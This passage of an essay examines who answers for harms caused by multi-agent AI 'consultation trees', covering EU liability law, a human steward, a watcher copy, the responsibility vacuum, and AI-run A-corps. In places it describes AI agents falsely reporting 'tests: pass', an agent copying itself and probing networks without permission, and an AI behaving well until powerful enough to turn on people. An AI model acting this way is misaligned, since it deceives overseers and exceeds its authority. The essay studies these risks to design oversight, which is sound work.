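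The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Its disclosure rules would be especially useful in a claim over a consultation tree's answer. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the questions and answers the copies exchanged. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

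The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. If a tree recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and a patient is injured, the patient could succeed by showing that the system was probably defective and probably caused the injury, without identifying which copy went wrong.

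The rejected applicants would gain much less from the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. According to its recitals, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. Unless the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological injury, the applicants would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination in lending, and would most likely sue the lender.

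## Changing how responsibility is assigned before an answer is given

A lawsuit against the lender would begin only after the applicants had lost their loans, and everyone involved would still have an excuse. The firm that runs the service could remove many of these excuses beforehand by deciding who must prevent which failures. It would start with how the tree splits questions, because the law was left out at that step in the lender's case.

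### A person in charge of the splitting

Thompson proposes a similar approach for governments, called prospective design responsibility. An organisation makes particular people responsible for monitoring its structure and changing it when necessary. If they neglect this, he writes, "we will know whom to blame", even if many people contributed to the failure itself.

The structure of a consultation tree is mainly the template for splitting questions, so the firm would put one person, the steward, in charge of it. She decides what each copy sees, which legal limits go with each subquestion and what the checkers check, and she can stop the service.

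Thompson warns against simply adding this duty to an existing job. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling was also responsible for promoting it. He thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if the agency had not been corrupt. A steward whose bonus depends on how many answers the firm sells would have the same conflict.

He also wants some overseers to represent the people at risk, for example through a citizens' advisory council of 10 to 20 members that includes local residents. People from the excluded districts might have recognised the lender's list of postcodes immediately.

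All this involves more people in a problem of many hands, and someone may then have to oversee the overseers. Thompson's solution is to give the higher body a different job. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. He favours an independent board that would choose the agency for each new security but would not review the ratings. The firm could likewise have someone outside its sales team choose who tests the steward's template. Congress dropped the board from the final law, so there is little evidence of how well it would work.

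### How much one person can answer for

Having the steward approve every answer can leave nobody responsible, a problem Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They consider companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it, and a human must approve each change. They argue that this can create a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect but nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision, and capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into it and how it could go wrong.

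With 100,000 answers a year and 250 working days, 400 answers need a decision each day. If a proper check takes half an hour, one person can verify 16 in an eight-hour day. A steward who had to approve all 400 would have 72 seconds for each, so she would probably approve whatever the checkers had approved. Her approval would look the same in the record as one based on careful reading.

Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated checks make matters worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at the results of the checks instead of the material. This is plausible, but preventing harm and making somebody responsible are different aims. A checker with a map of where the minority lives could have persuaded the others to reject the lender's rule, or blocked it if one no vote were enough, without improving the steward's understanding.

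They also claim that once G exceeds H by enough, verification stops working altogether. Their argument is conceptual, with no data to support such a sharp break. A steward could read 16 well-chosen answers a day and openly leave the rest unread. That wouldn't be possible in the companies they describe, which require a person to approve every decision.

They see three ways out, each with a price:

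| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Limit decisions to the number people can verify | The company loses much of the speed it wanted from automation |
| Make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or the whole system | That person must accept risks from decisions she has not examined |
| Let the system decide and make the organisation liable | Nobody is individually responsible for a decision, and the necessary law is largely undeveloped |

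The steward's job is an example of the second option. The first may take less work than it seems to if the danger is concentrated in a few requests. If only 500 requests a year concern lending, she could properly read the two answers a day in an hour.

Another proposal treats responsibility as a property of the whole system and requires its agents to reach agreement that fits human values and that people can verify. Agreement alone would not have helped the lender, because all five checkers agreed. Someone must still be assigned to verify what they agreed on.

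Naming a person also risks making them a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. A steward who had 72 seconds per answer, or who needed the sales director's permission to change the template, would be in this position.

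Thompson describes a different abuse, in which a leader publicly accepts full responsibility, suffers few consequences, and so ends the search for anyone else responsible. The firm should guard against both abuses by writing down in advance what the steward can change, what she can see and how much time she has. If she asks for a map and the firm refuses to buy one, the firm should record who refused.

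### A copy that reads the whole case

The steward can't read most answers, so the firm could add a copy, W, that receives the original request, the finished answer and any relevant background, such as the map. W would have a duty to object if the answer would do something unlawful or something the customer would not want. An objection would hold the answer back until the steward replied in writing. Without the power to delay an answer, W might achieve as little as the agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments whose teammates ignored their objections.

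This weakens the tree's security, because W reads everything, including any hostile message hidden in the data. The firm can limit the damage by letting W hold answers back but never write them. An attacker who corrupts W could then block good answers or prevent an objection, but could not use W to insert anything into the answer.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose 50 of the year's 100,000 answers are harmful, and W objects to 40 of these and to 2% of the rest. W would raise about 2,040 objections, of which only one in 51 would be justified. The steward would receive about eight each working day and, at half an hour each, spend four hours on them. After 50 false alarms, she might start dismissing objections without reading them carefully.

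W can fail in the same way as the other copies because it shares their disposition. If Hugh has never connected postcodes with ethnicity, he may read the whole case and still see nothing wrong. Asking W "Who would this rule shut out?" is therefore better than telling it to be careful. Running W on a different model might help too, but different models often make the same mistakes.

### A record that leads to a person

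When W objects, the steward needs to know where the problem came from. In the lender's case, the record should connect the postcode condition to S's rule, P's list and the questions R asked, and those questions to the version of the template in use and the person who approved it. A developer debugging the tree can stop at the faulty step, but a record meant to establish responsibility has to lead to a person.

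The copies must not be able to read this record, because it would show them what their answers were for. The firm must also protect it from outsiders, since it contains applicants' data and would show an attacker how the tree splits questions.

Even a complete record can mislead. Romanchuk and Bondar describe software that accepts the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output as proof that the tests ran. A checker could write "lawful: yes" without checking anything. The record should therefore include the comparison with the map, not just a statement that somebody made it. The firm also shouldn't let an automated investigator decide whom to blame, since even the best methods often pick the wrong step.

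### Thin and thick identity

Tracing a record to a person can be fairly easy if one firm runs every copy. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses cheap agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, the other AIs insist that they acted within his instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

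Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need in such a case. One of them, thin identity, ties each act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Making this link is difficult partly because people who create or use AI agents risk liability for them, and so have a reason to obscure it.

Thick identity divides AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity because owners often can't foresee what their agents will do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who murders people. The law may hold Walmart liable if the company could have prevented the crime, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee.

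The usual ways of identifying an agent don't work for an AI that can be copied. It has no body to follow, and a single conversation may run on chips on several continents. A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and the conversation so far, and it may exist for only a few seconds. Copies of one model also don't necessarily share a goal. If one has to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen, they might cooperate or compete for the same money.

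Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the number of agents the law should count depends on how their goals are related. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as separate agents. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law must treat them as a single agent and punish both.

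### A company owned by humans and run by AIs

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners would have to disclose who they were, which would provide thin identity.

A managing AI would hold a cryptographic key to the company and could give other AIs limited permissions. For example, one copy might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The law would treat anything an AI did with the company's credentials as the company's own act, even if the AI had exceeded its authority.

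Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone having to inspect the AIs' goals. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. The managing AI would give broad powers only to AIs that shared its goals, since others might spend the money on something else. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals and to respond to fines.

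They have built an online simulation that lets readers see how language models respond to changing legal incentives, but the simulation does not test whether AI-run companies would become coherent agents. They also concede in a footnote that a human owner whose goals differed from the AI's could take the company's assets as dividends and close it. An AI that expected this would have less reason to protect those assets.

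The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $100,000 caused $2 million of harm, its assets would cover 5%. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could still make the owners pay in some cases, for example if they had given the company too little capital.

Suppose the firm runs the lender's tree as an A-corp, and all eight copies share one goal and one owner. Thin identity adds little here, because every copy already leads to the same firm. Registration would still help applicants find that firm, which they never chose to deal with. Arbel and colleagues want registration to become compulsory eventually, partly because people harmed by strangers cannot check whom they are dealing with.

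Thick identity also becomes simple. Eight copies with one goal count as one agent, like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. The law can fine the company without choosing between P and S, and can still fine it after both are gone.

But the A-corp's internal discipline would not have prevented the exclusion. The managing AI is supposed to keep power away from AIs with different goals, and this example has none, so every copy would pass and S would still receive a question that did not mention the law. A fine might lead the company to correct this, but only if somebody who outlasts the tree can find the cause and change the template. The company would still need a steward, or a lasting AI that could do her job.

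It is also doubtful that the copies share one goal. S looked for the most profitable rule, while the checkers judged technical soundness. If an AI's goals depend partly on its instructions, as in the flight example, the tree may contain several agents. Fining the company avoids the need to decide how many there are.

### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AIs may not. Arbel and colleagues answer that a fine only has to get in the way of an agent's goals to work, whatever the agent feels. This is a good answer if AI agents respond to fines this way, which only experience can show.

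A more worrying objection is that an AI might behave well while its company grew rich, then turn against people once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that the authorities could see and seize those held by an A-corp. An AI that could prosper lawfully would also have less reason to rebel, and other A-corps that benefited from the legal order would have reason to defend it. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem. Seizing assets would work only if the authorities recognised the danger while they could still enforce the law.

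Critics may also fear that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the gains from automation will go to someone even without A-corps, possibly to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They add that humans could still vote and regulate AI. However, rich companies often influence the politicians who regulate them, and it isn't clear why A-corps would be different.

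Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that making AI systems legal persons would give them a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that this would be true without registration and disclosure. They criticise the bill because it requires a company to include "Automatizada" in its name but does not require digital keys or disclosure of its ultimate owners.

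Humans might still have some control over the companies. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill would require a human administrator to oversee operations. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that the governing bloc in the Senate moved in August to require that identifiable humans be responsible, and that the bill could still change. An administrator who could not follow what the AIs were doing might satisfy such a requirement and become a moral crumple zone.

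### Testing the whole tree

Before opening the service, the firm should test complete trees as well as individual copies, because every answer in the lender's tree would pass if inspected alone. A tester has to give the tree a lender's request and compare the finished rule with a map.

The number of tests the firm needs depends on which requests it tests. If one lending request in ten fails, testing 30 lending requests gives the firm a 96% chance of seeing a failure, but it would need about 6,000 ordinary requests for similar confidence. The steward should therefore test each kind of request that could seriously affect people, using cases where the customer leaves out an important limit.

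Whole-tree tests are expensive because every case requires a full run and someone to judge the result. They also go out of date when the firm changes the model, the template or the number of copies. Above all, they find only the harms testers look for. A team that compares every lending rule with a map of where ethnic minorities live may still miss a rule that excludes disabled applicants.

### Repairing what the copies share

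If a harmful answer gets past the tests, discarding S, the copy that erred, is pointless because it has already finished and its replacement would probably choose the same rule. The steward can rerun S's question with the map and the law to find out whether she should correct the template or ask the developer to correct the model.

Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for blaming a "failure of imagination", as if everyone should be more imaginative. A finding that the copies should be more careful would be just as useless. The steward needs to know which question left out which limit, and whether anyone could realistically have noticed the omission.

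Changing the template takes less work than retraining the model, but each addition gives copies more information about the case and may weaken the tree's security. A narrow repair can also fail, as when the firm bans postcodes and S uses telephone area codes instead. Retraining has wider effects because it changes every copy. A model that learns to suspect unlawful discrimination everywhere may start refusing harmless requests, so the firm would have to repeat its tests on other subjects.

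The firm should also keep the old model and template in a secure place where investigators can rerun them. METR's investigators could not rerun the main model after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Keeping a dangerous model is also risky, because someone might steal or misuse it.

### The lender asks again

Suppose the lender makes the same request after the firm has adopted these practices. The steward's template now gives S the relevant law and the map, and includes the question of whom the rule would exclude.

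The tree would most likely stop the unlawful rule at S, which could choose the most profitable lawful rule instead. If that rule raised profit by only 7%, R would have to tell the lender that the tree had found no lawful way to reach 10%. The lender might be disappointed, but that is better than unknowingly breaking the law.

If S wrongly concluded that its original rule was lawful, W would see that the rule rejected 90% of minority applicants and 30% of everyone else. W should then hold the rule back. The steward would have half an hour to examine it, because she reads every answer about lending. Finally, the lender would receive the rejection rates with the rule and would have to confirm that it had checked them before using the rule.

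| What went wrong | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|
| The template left out the law or the map | The steward, or whoever refused to let her include them |
| The firm opened the service without testing lending requests | Whoever had the duty to test them |
| S and W had the facts, but the model ignored them | The developer if it should have found the fault, and the firm if it should have tested for it |
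| W objected and the steward released the rule | The steward |
| The lender ignored the rejection rates | The lender |

These safeguards are less independent than they look. S and W may run on the same model, and S, W, the steward and the lender may all rely on the same map. If the map is out of date, all four could approve a rule that excludes the minority. Whoever had the duty to keep the map current would be responsible for that.

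If that person had taken every reasonable care and the map was still wrong, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The steward would still have to explain the failure to the applicants and correct the template, and the lender would have to reconsider their applications. The firm should have assigned those duties before the lender asked its question.
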